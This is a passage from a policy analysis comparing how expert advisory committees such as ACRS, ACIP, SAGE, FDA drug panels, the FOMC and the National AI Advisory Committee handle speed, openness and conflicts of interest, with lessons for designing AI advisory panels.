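The schedule caused most of the trouble. After a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, the agency cut its target for the whole review from 26 months to 19, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A plan recorded by ACRS (2025) would compress seven committee meetings into three. TerraPower submitted revisions to its application on 3 October, five days before the subcommittee met. According to a summary of an official notice in PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* (2025), the committee would also reduce its functions to the minimum necessary.

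It is too early to say whether the committee missed anything as a result. Its detailed letter openly describes the gaps in the design, and meetings can be a wasteful way to review a document. But the committee was faster partly because it did less work, which an outsider looking only at the 39 days would mistake for efficiency.

### Vaccines: what happens when an official replaces the members

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised on vaccines since 1964. Its work groups, which include committee members, outside specialists and government staff, review evidence in private between meetings. They then present it to the full committee, which debates and votes in public. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendations.

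This arrangement can be very fast once the preparation is done. A work group had been following the Covid-19 vaccines for months when the US drug regulator authorised the first one on 11 December 2020. ACIP voted to recommend it the next day.

ACIP's advice also has legal consequences that are unusual for an advisory body. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, and another programme buys vaccines for children from a list the committee establishes.

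On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 ACIP members, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). History of Vaccines reports that he accused them of persistent conflicts of interest and of acting as a "rubber stamp" for new vaccines. Previous secretaries had also appointed the members, but usually a few at a time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* (2026), they had traditionally relied on scientific and medical organisations for nominations, which officials then vetted.

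The new committee voted to weaken several recommendations, including the one for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children, without a committee vote. The government defended this in court by calling ACIP a "purely advisory entity" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). Officials had thus got around the old committee's judgment both by changing its members and by acting without it.

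The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that they were likely to succeed. Groom Law Group's *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations* reports that he suspended 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January changes. He relied partly on FACA's requirement of fair balance, and wrote that only six of the 15 people then on the committee seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. The committee's charter called for such expertise, according to AJMC (2026), and this made the appointments easier to challenge. The ruling suggests that a specific charter can make FACA's loose requirement of balance stricter.

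The ruling came more than nine months after the dismissals and left the country without a working committee. ACIP has not met since. The government appealed to get its appointees back, but did not appeal the parts of the order on the votes and the childhood schedule. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the hearing on 6 October. The government's lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while Murphy might block any new members too. The chief appeals judge complained that Murphy had not explained why he was entitled to block the appointees, and the medical groups replied that the order protected public health.

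Meanwhile, new vaccines have had no route to a recommendation. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* gives the example of a Moderna flu vaccine that the drug regulator approved on 5 August 2026. Insurers do not have to cover it for people aged 50 to 64, and some patients have paid for it themselves. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (Jaxen, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to Kennedy's aims, reports that the CDC asked for nominations on 30 October, and that by mid-November it had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for 24 to 26 February 2027.

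The two-tier structure did not protect ACIP's independence. Work groups and public votes limit what members can do out of public view, but they don't restrict who can appoint or dismiss members, so replacing the members can produce the opposite advice even if the procedures stay the same.

Kennedy's defenders can reply that an elected government must be able to change its advisers, and that members who could never be dismissed might protect an industry or a fashionable theory for decades. These are good reasons to set fixed terms and to remove individual members with serious conflicts, but much weaker reasons to dismiss 17 people at once, because they are unlikely all to have had the same conflict and because Kennedy then chose every replacement himself. The next section examines the statistical evidence on whether financial ties change votes.

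The loss of HEPAP drew less attention and raised less suspicion of bias, but the cause was similar because both committees depended on officials who could remove them. Such closures became common in 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services disbanded 77 advisory boards that year, more than a quarter of its total, after terminating only two in fiscal year 2024, according to a *Nature* analysis in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

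A statute gives an advisory body some protection. AIP reported that when the National Science Foundation closed many of its committees, five continued because the law required them. The Atomic Energy Act has also kept ACRS in existence, though with a compressed schedule. But several statutes rely on ACIP's recommendations, and none of them prevented its members' removal. To protect an AI panel, a law would therefore have to cover its members' terms and the grounds for removing them, as well as the panel's existence.

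### Epidemics: fast advice and late publication

SAGE advises the UK government during emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer for England chaired it and brought in different specialists for different questions. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, included several teams, mostly from universities, that ran separate models of the epidemic. The subgroup compared their results and agreed a joint view, which SAGE considered along with other evidence before advising ministers.

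SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. It had met fifteen times by 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Minutes of SAGE 15 meeting regarding Covid response, dated 13/03/2020*. That is about two meetings a week, compared with the Defense Innovation Board's four a year. SAGE did not have to announce its meetings or admit the public, and many of its specialists already advised the government on epidemics.

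The public learned much less, and learned it later. The government did not publish a list of participants until early May, more than three months after the first meeting, and released most of the early minutes at the end of that month. The country had gone into lockdown on 23 March. While the main decisions were still open, outside scientists could not check the reasoning or point out which kinds of expert were missing.

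The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on these decisions in November 2025. According to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the UK's four governments eventually received clear advice to impose a lockdown, but a lockdown was needed only because they had failed to act promptly and effectively before. Frequent meetings had not led to prompt action. An advisory body can give advice sooner, but ministers control how long they then take to decide. An outsider who cannot see the advice will struggle to tell whether advisers or ministers caused a delay.

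The inquiry also found that the government's economic and social advice was much less transparent than its scientific advice. Ministers kept saying they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that they relied on SAGE alone. The inquiry suggested that this may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts received, according to extracts in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

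Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, gave the inquiry a different explanation for the abuse. He said that publishing SAGE's advice and minutes had made it worse, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Members needed counselling and security advice. Both explanations could be true. People could attack the scientists because their names were public, and had more reason to because ministers implied that the scientists were in charge. If so, a government could name its experts and still reduce the danger to them by publishing the other advice it received and taking responsibility for its decisions.

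Despite this drawback, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends that governments publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as soon as possible, unless there is a good reason not to. It also proposes a register of experts willing to serve in different kinds of emergency, which would save time on recruitment. The UK government has said it broadly agrees with the recommendations.

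### What made advice fast, and who changed the drafts

The four bodies answered very different questions, so their times are not a ranking.

| | HEPAP | ACRS | ACIP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical work** | P5, a subpanel of 30 | Subcommittee | Work groups | Modelling subgroup and others |
| **Formal advice** | Parent panel, by public vote | Full committee, by public letter | Full committee, by public vote | SAGE, in private |
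| **Private part** | P5's deliberations | Some company documents | Work-group meetings | Meetings at both levels |
| **Publication** | Public debate on the report 401 days after the request | Letter ten days after the final meeting | Votes in open meetings | Names after more than three months, most early minutes after about four |
| **Speed** | 401 days for a ten-year plan | 39 days from first subcommittee meeting to letter | One day after authorisation in December 2020; no meetings since the March 2026 order | About two meetings a week in early 2020 |
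| **What went wrong** | The department abolished it in 2025 | A faster schedule cut seven planned meetings to three | The secretary replaced every member, then a judge blocked most successors | Governments acted late and misdescribed the role of its advice |

Having standing members and preparing early seem to have mattered more for speed than meeting in private. P5 worked mostly in private and took over a year, while ACRS held open meetings and finished in less than six weeks. Recruiting P5's members took up to 90 days, more than twice as long as the final stage of the Kemmerer review. HEPAP's public debate took two days, so dropping it would have saved almost no time.

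P5 had a much larger task, and ACRS had been studying the TerraPower design for over a year. Such preparation partly explains how an advisory body can act quickly. ACIP could vote within a day in 2020 because its members were already appointed and a work group had studied the vaccines. In 2026 it could not vote because it had too few members.

Access to data mattered too. TerraPower could not build its reactor without a permit, and drug companies cannot sell a vaccine without submitting trial results to a regulator. An AI panel could copy the standing membership of ACRS and still wait weeks for a frontier lab's test results if no law or agreement required the lab to provide them.

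Private meetings save some time in an emergency. SAGE could call one at short notice, whereas the US rules in force in 2020 normally required 15 days' notice. Such a rule would probably have delayed SAGE's first meeting more than later ones, because an agency can announce a series of dates in advance. A notice period is a greater obstacle for a panel responding to a single unexpected incident.

The histories contain less evidence on whether parent committees change what subcommittees send them. HEPAP obtained promises of clarification, but its rules left every revision to P5. ACRS published only the letter its full committee had agreed, so a reader cannot tell what the members changed. SAGE's minutes mostly record agreed conclusions and do not show how much it changed the modellers' estimates. The recent dispute over ACIP was about who its members were, and provides little evidence of how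 they treated the work groups' proposals. The clearest example of a parent committee making a substantive change in public is still the Defense Innovation Board's amendment on switching off military AI.

Parent committees may still be useful, because a subcommittee that expects hours of public questions may write a more careful draft, and the minutes would not show this. But a government that wants the parent committee to correct mistakes should let it amend individual recommendations, and should publish both the subcommittee's draft and the final text.

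Four cases are too few to settle these questions. These bodies are well known partly because of dramatic events such as lawsuits and inquiries, which a committee that quietly gives sound advice for 30 years does not attract. The American events of 2025 and 2026 may also be atypical, although a designer should still plan for them. Nor can we test whether the Kemmerer review would have turned out differently with seven meetings, or the pandemic with open meetings.

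The evidence available to advisers also differs. ACRS could compare TerraPower's plans with earlier sodium-cooled reactors, and ACIP usually works from clinical trials. AI safety has few agreed tests and no comparable record of past designs, so its experts may disagree about what counts as evidence of danger. SAGE in early 2020 is the nearest match because it had to advise on something new that was changing every week, but its modellers could draw on decades of research on other epidemics.

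## Statistical studies and experiments on conflicts and open meetings

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused the vaccine committee's members of conflicts of interest before he replaced them all. Most research on whether such conflicts change advice has studied other committees, which advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. These committees suit such research because they record their votes on particular drugs and their members publicly declare financial ties. The best evidence on openness comes from the US central bank, whose rate-setters learned in 1993 that there were transcripts of discussions they had thought were private.

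### Financial ties and votes on drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined the agendas and transcripts of all 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie to a company with an interest in the outcome. At 22%, more than half the members did. Recusals were rare, at about 1% of attendances. These figures depend on what people chose to declare, because the FDA refused to release the underlying forms. The study also had an institutional tie to Public Citizen, the campaign group whose review board cleared it and which had threatened in 2001 to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure.

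The researchers compared how members with and without ties voted at the same meeting. Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no question about a specific drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they could not show a difference between the two groups. Removing meetings where nobody had a tie left 23.

At those 23 meetings, members with any tie were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 17%. The article at one point describes this as a 10% greater chance that the whole meeting would favour the drug, but the calculation compares individual votes. The effect came from members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who were 20% more likely to vote in favour. The estimate for ties to the maker itself was based on only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to rule out a large bias in either direction.

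It seems odd that people paid by a rival company would favour a drug, but Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate general sympathy for the industry. They also suggest that the FDA may have screened out members with the most serious ties to the maker, leaving the milder cases in the data.

The researchers then recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the majority did not change at any meeting.

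### How a tie can change votes but not the result

Ties can influence committee members without changing the outcome of a vote. Suppose a committee has 13 members, three of whom have ties, and that those three all vote in favour of any drug when they would have split 2–1 in favour without the ties.

| | Popular drug | Disputed drug |
|---|---|---|
| The ten members without ties | 7–3 for | 6–4 against |
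| All 13, if ties had no effect | 9–4 for | 7–6 against |
| All 13, with one vote changed by a tie | 10–3 for | 7–6 for |

The ties change one vote in both cases. The popular drug would have won anyway, while the disputed drug wins only because of that vote. A study of ten popular drugs would find biased votes but no changed outcomes, and that would not show the bias was harmless.

The example exaggerates the size of the effect. If a member without ties has a two-thirds chance of voting for a drug, a 10% increase gives a member with ties a chance of about 73%. Three members with ties would add about a fifth of a vote per meeting on average, which matters only when the committee is almost evenly divided.

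The example also shows a weakness in the recount. Excluding the three members cuts the popular drug's margin from seven votes to four. But if their ties had no effect, the margin would still fall from five to four, because excluding them removes two supporters and only one opponent. The smaller margins at 31 meetings are therefore poor evidence of bias, especially since many of the votes were unanimous in the drug's favour. Comparing individual votes at the same meeting provides better evidence.

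Some votes are close enough for members with conflicts to decide the outcome. In 2005 an FDA panel considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting took place after the four years covered by their study, and the FDA's classification of it would have excluded it anyway. The study's finding that removing members with conflicts would have changed no majority therefore applies only to the meetings it examined.

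### One company or several

A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), separated ties that Lurie and colleagues had grouped together. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug than members without ties (odds ratio 1.49). Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors were not significantly more likely to do so (1.16). The association was strongest for members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone (4.97).

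An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If members without ties vote for a drug 60% of the time, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.49 gives odds of about 2.2, or voting for the drug about 69% of the time. For members of the drug maker's advisory board, the same calculation gives 88%. The 60% is an assumption, but the example shows that the first kind of tie is associated with a modest difference in voting, and advisory board membership with a very large one.

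The two studies' findings on ties to the maker appear to conflict, but they can be reconciled. Lurie and colleagues had only 11 relevant meetings and did not separate members with ties only to the maker from those who also had ties to its rivals. If only exclusive ties matter, mixing the two groups would dilute the effect. Pham-Kanter's results are harder to reconcile with the earlier finding about competitors. An expert who works for five companies may have little reason to favour any one of them, but the earlier explanation implies that she should still favour the industry as a whole.

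Neither study can separate the effect of the money from companies' preference for sympathetic advisers, and the two call for different remedies. If money changes advisers' minds, ending a contract a year before the vote might help. But if companies pick advisers who already agree with them, those advisers would vote the same way after their contracts ended, so an agency would need to look for a range of opinions as well as an absence of financial conflicts.

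### Later work on patients, the public and the regulator

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence that members' ties affect their votes, with some studies finding no significant association. In several of the studies, ties appeared to become less common among members after Congress changed the law in 2007.

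The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at meetings. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. The most likely reason is that companies select supportive speakers, since they have no reason to bring patients whom their drugs harmed. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions on which a company had flown a speaker to the meeting.

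Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, in which 43% of public speakers reported a conflict of interest. PharmaVoice points out that the FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it, so the true share may be higher. Opening a meeting to the public therefore does not guarantee that a committee will hear from people without a stake in the result.

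Committee members who represent the public can also have ties to industry. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied the patient and consumer representatives who sit alongside scientists on FDA drug committees. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Often nobody mentioned the affiliation at the meeting. The researchers counted these ties but did not test whether they affected votes. Their figures are probably too low, because they assumed that a group had no company donors when they could not find a list of its donors.

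A biased vote affects patients only if the regulator follows it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA acted in line with its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, the FDA favoured approval more often than the advisers did. The FDA also consulted committees less often over that period. Assessing industry influence on drug approvals therefore requires looking at the agency's own decisions, including its decisions not to seek advice.

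### Experiments on disclosure

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can make advice more biased. The researchers attributed this to two motives. Some advisers felt morally free to exaggerate because they had warned their listeners, while others exaggerated to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply. Listeners did discount the advice, but by too little.

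Together, these reactions can leave a listener with a worse estimate of the danger, even though disclosure tells him more about the adviser. Suppose an adviser believes that a product has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, but gains if others think it is safer. Without disclosure, she says 15% and the listener believes her, so he is wrong by five points. If she discloses her interest, she feels free to say 10%. The listener adds three points to allow for her bias, and his estimate of 13% is wrong by seven points.

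*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) followed up with more studies of these two motives and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) added competition. In that experiment, advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an incentive to promote a particular jar. Compulsory disclosure could again make the bias worse, but it might also be unnecessary when advisers had to compete for clients and so had a reputation to protect.

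Other laboratories have had better results with disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the disagreement, including experiments which suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce disclosure's harmful effects. Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because many of the experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Listeners can easily discount a known liar, but a doctor or engineer with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe her own slanted advice. The objection is fair, although Cain co-wrote the original study and is not a neutral judge of its critics.

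Advisory committees differ from these experiments in ways that should limit the harm from exaggeration. In the laboratory, a single adviser typically speaks to a listener who knows little, whereas a committee member who exaggerates faces colleagues who can contradict her and whom she will meet again. Agencies also use disclosure to decide whether someone should take part at all, a use the experiments do not test.

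The FDA's experience suggests that agencies do not necessarily act on the ties they learn about. In January 2002 the agency began to require advisory committee members to declare the type and value of their ties at meetings about specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that members almost always complied, but that the rule had little effect on how many had ties or how often the FDA excluded them. The rule did not ask members to name the competitor involved, and the share of cases in which they did so fell from 54% before the rule to 1% afterwards.

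### The transcripts that nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Unlike an advisory body, it makes decisions, but its members weigh technical evidence together, as expert advisers do. Seven governors, who are based in Washington, and the presidents of 12 regional banks take part in the discussion, and 12 of the 19 vote.

From the 1970s, staff of the Federal Open Market Committee recorded its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the recordings were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish them after five years and later extended this to future meetings. Researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they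 knew the transcripts would be published. Because members did not choose when the change happened, it is unlikely that an earlier shift in their discussions caused it.

Greenspan had opposed publication. He told Congress that members would stop airing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) used the transcripts to compare what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997, and found that the votes understated disagreement. According to Meade's corrected figures, voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time but officially dissented only 7.5% of the time. Members without a vote disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. (Her original article put spoken disagreement at 28% and 34%, and some accounts may still repeat those numbers.) A unanimous vote by an advisory committee, or a report that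 a subcommittee agreed by consensus, may similarly hide a good deal of doubt.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used the same 72 meetings to test whether the prospect of publication changed what members said. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan, even allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. They also became less likely to criticise a proposal in discussion and then vote for it. As expected, the release of transcripts did not affect members' votes, which the committee had always published.

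A longer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026, working paper), shows more clearly how much disagreement fell. It covers 5,570 recommendations that members made at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman 29% of the time. Afterwards their rate fell by about ten percentage points, and the regional presidents' rate fell by about four.

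These comparisons are weaker because the economy was calmer for much of the later period, and people disagree less when the right interest rate is easier to see. Statistical controls can only partly account for this.

### Discipline against conformity

Despite the drop in dissent, members who know that others will read their words might prepare better. Economists call this better preparation the discipline effect, and the pressure to agree with the group the conformity effect. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tried to measure both in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, using software to identify the topics that each member discussed at the 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006.

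To account for changes in the economy, they compared new and experienced members at the same meetings. Everyone in the room has the same economic news, but a newcomer has more reputation to build, so publication should affect her more. They also analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented prepared assessments of the economy. Greenspan then stated his view on interest rates, and members had to respond largely without preparation.

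After 1993, the newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics in the prepared part of the meeting, relative to experienced members, which is consistent with more preparation. In the debate on interest rates, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language of disagreement, which looks like conformity. Meetings as a whole became more scripted and less interactive.

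To judge which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members took up the topics a newcomer had raised. The newcomers became more influential after the change, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as important as conformity. That conclusion is reasonable if colleagues take up a topic because it is informative, but the measure does not show whether the committee set better interest rates.

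Iaryczower and colleagues addressed that question with a mathematical model of how members weigh evidence, policy preferences and reputation. They estimated that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, helping in recessions but doing some harm in booms. The overall gain came mainly from members holding back their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates in order to look competent and impartial. So some of the lost dissent that worried Meade and Stasavage may have been merely bias. These estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe which interest rate was right at each meeting.

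The same study found that openness encouraged members to speak for a constituency. Once the regional presidents expected publication, their recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely. Advisory committee members who represent particular industries or groups might likewise use public sessions to show the people who sent them that they are doing their job.

### When the real debate moves elsewhere

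A committee can also respond to openness by meeting privately beforehand. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) explains why, using a model in which three experts choose between the status quo and a change. Each expert may be competent or incompetent, and does not know which. Competent experts reach the same view, so visible disagreement suggests to the public that at least one expert is incompetent.

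Secrecy does not remove this concern about reputation. In the model, the experts begin with doubts about the change, so they should adopt it only if all three find evidence for it. The public sees only the decision, but can infer from a change that all three agreed. If the public initially puts the chance that an expert is competent at 50%, the paper's formulas imply that it will raise this estimate to 64% after a change and lower it to 46% after a decision against one. Experts who care enough about their reputations will therefore be tempted to adopt the change even when only two of them find evidence for it. To look united, a private committee can give bolder advice than its evidence supports.

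Publishing the discussion removes that temptation, because the public can see who disagreed. But the experts still want to hide their disagreement, so they settle it privately beforehand and then show agreement in the public meeting. If everyone attends the private meeting, publishing the discussion makes no difference. If some members are left out, the group may decide without their information, and the result is typically worse than that of a closed meeting.

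Swank and colleagues believe that the FOMC did this to some extent after 1993. Hansen and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that Greenspan met governors individually before meetings, but point out that the committee's rules discouraged gatherings of the whole group. They also repeated their analysis using only the regional presidents, who worked far from Washington and had fewer chances to talk to him informally, and found stronger results. On the other hand, Iaryczower and colleagues found that spoken disagreement fell more among governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan. Private conversations could explain this, but so could concern about reputation, which they estimated was stronger in the typical governor.

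In a two-tier structure, the subcommittee is in effect an official pre-meeting. Its advantage over a lunch is that the agency knows it takes place and chooses who attends. But under the model, any relevant knowledge held by parent committee members outside the subcommittee will be wasted if they see the draft only after the subcommittee's members have agreed to defend it.

### How much of this applies to AI advice

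The drug studies mostly concern weaker ties than those of a frontier lab's employee. The FDA lets industry representatives attend these committees but not vote, and Lurie and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. In that study, 81% of the consulting arrangements with a stated value were worth $10,000 or less. The closest match to a lab employee in Pham-Kanter's data is a member of a single company's advisory board, for whom the association was strongest. Someone whose entire salary and shareholding come from one lab would presumably lean at least as strongly, but none of these studies measured ties like that.

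Medicine also has more experts to choose from than frontier AI. Seven of the 16 committees in the 2006 study had declared ties at 20% of attendances or fewer, which Lurie and colleagues took as evidence that an agency can find independent experts if it tries hard enough. Drug committees can recruit from thousands of hospitals and universities, where many doctors have prescribed the type of drug under review, whereas very few people outside a frontier lab have worked with its unreleased models.

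A vote for or against a drug is also much easier to analyse than most advice on AI. An AI panel might have to say which tests a company should run, or how worrying a result is. A member with a conflict could influence that advice by replacing "must" with "should", or by keeping a topic out of the draft, and the final vote could still be unanimous. To detect this, researchers would need the successive drafts and a record of who asked for each change, which a subcommittee need not publish.

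Even if a single AI panel took yes-or-no votes, it would produce too few to test reliably for bias. Suppose that members without ties vote in favour 60% of the time and members with ties 69%, as in the example above. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need more than 400 votes from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A panel of 15, half of them with ties, that voted on four questions a year would take about 14 years to produce that many. For a long time, therefore, a study that finds no bias in an AI panel's votes will be very weak evidence that there is none.

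Like an AI panel, the FOMC has to judge an uncertain situation on incomplete evidence. But it meets eight times a year to answer roughly the same question, with a large staff to supply the data, so newcomers have an obvious way to prepare. Members of an AI panel who first see a company's test results on the day of the meeting cannot study them in advance, so publishing the transcript might pressure them to conform without making them better prepared.

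AI advisers would also have a different audience from central bankers. A central banker who wants a good reputation has to impress economists, politicians and financial markets, which want different things. For many AI specialists, the most attractive future employers are the companies whose models they would review, and published minutes would show those companies who had criticised them. Members who want to look competent may therefore also want to look agreeable to industry, and Iaryczower and colleagues' favourable result for openness might not hold.

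Delaying publication would reduce that risk, but the delay would do much more harm for AI than for interest rates. Economists can still learn from FOMC transcripts released after five years. Under the same rule, a transcript published in 2026 would describe a meeting about AI held in 2021, well before the release of GPT-4, and would come too late for anyone to correct the advice.

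## The record of AI advisory panels

AI panels take too few votes for anyone to test them for bias, so the evidence about them is mainly what they published and what officials did next. In the United States, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) left a much fuller record than later bodies.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

A defence act that became law in January 2021 required the US secretary of commerce to set up the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Its members first met 16 months later, on 4 May 2022. The committee's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 25 members. Twelve worked for companies, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google and the committee's vice-chair. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each had one employee on the committee. Seven members were academics, and the other six came from non-profit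 groups, a software trade association and the labour movement.

The committee divided itself into five working groups. Between May 2022 and May 2024 it held 18 numbered meetings, all announced in the Federal Register, and produced 18 sets of recommendations. It also published 12 documents that it called "non-decisional", such as findings and annual reports.

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) started slowly. It published its first annual report a year after its first meeting, and its first document labelled as a recommendation in August 2023. After that it could work much faster. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and NAIAC published a recommendation on how to implement it the next month. The vaccine committee had also been quick once its members were in place and knew the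 subject.

### From a safety hearing to published advice

NAIAC's advice on AI safety began with a public hearing, held online on 5 March 2024. NAIAC (2024) scheduled 15 witnesses in two panels of seven or eight. The hearing was to last a little under three hours, which left about ten minutes per witness on average, including questions. The first panel discussed what "AI safety" should mean and the second discussed how to achieve it. One witness came from Google DeepMind, one from OpenAI and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs created. Most of the others worked at universities or non-profit groups.

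The committee published its advice that May, between 57 and 87 days after the public hearing that began the process. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) credits the Safety, Trust and Rights working group with helping to prepare the text, and states that a quorum of the committee then "reviewed and approved" it.

The working group that drafted the safety advice had six contributors, from IBM, Salesforce, Microsoft, the start-up Vera, Stanford University and the research institute Data & Society. Clark, of Anthropic, and Manyika, of Google, were not listed as contributors, but they could comment on the advice as members of the full committee. Clark belonged to a different working group, on preparedness and competitiveness.

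Lab staff contributed mainly as witnesses. The document's footnotes cite William Isaac of DeepMind five times. They also cite a paper he co-wrote as the source for the finding that 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do rather than its effects on users or society. This is a sensible way to use people with a conflict of interest, because readers can see which claims came from them. The text also reports that a journalist had found little evidence of companies testing their models for harm to society, and a footnote refers readers to a contrary statement from OpenAI's witness.

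The committee's advice was broad. It found that AI safety includes social as well as technical problems, and that the field needs more empirical research and several methods of assessment. It recommended that the AI Safety Institute cover both near-term and long-term risks, and that the government fund more research. It described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", citing two of the academic witnesses. An official could not have used the document to decide whether to worry about a particular model, or what test result should cause alarm.

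That breadth may have been deliberate, since the institute was new and had to decide what to work on. It also made the document easier to agree on. Committee members from Anthropic, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and Nvidia could all accept that safety has many aspects, but they would probably have found it harder to agree on when a company should delay a release.

It is difficult to tell whether the full committee debated the draft thoroughly or rubber-stamped it. The hearing's agenda set aside ten minutes for members' own discussion, but on a different subject. Members probably approved the text at the 2 May meeting, the only one listed for that month, but the committee's web page marks the summary of that meeting as "coming soon". The published advice does not include a vote count, any dissent or the working group's original draft.

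### A subcommittee that advised the President

Congress also required NAIAC to have a subcommittee on law enforcement. Its ten members included a deputy to Miami's police chief, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and the head of AI at Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments. Only one member, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, also sat on the parent committee.

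According to NAIAC, this subcommittee was to advise the President on matters such as bias and the legal standards for police use of AI. It therefore had to follow the rules on open meetings, and it announced its meetings in the Federal Register. On 12 September 2023 it met for an hour, just before the parent committee met. It also had three working groups, where any private work could take place.

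The arrangement is useful for subjects the parent committee knows little about. NAIAC had no police officers, and a public subcommittee let outsiders hear from one. But it adds a layer of debate. If a working group drafts a text and both the subcommittee and the parent committee debate it, the specialists' work goes through two public meetings before it reaches the official.

The terms of all remaining NAIAC members were due to end in April 2025, and those of the subcommittee in March 2026. NIST called for new members in July 2026, 15 months after the main committee's terms had ended. A statute requires the committee to exist, but this did not ensure its seats were filled promptly.

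### A board of chief executives

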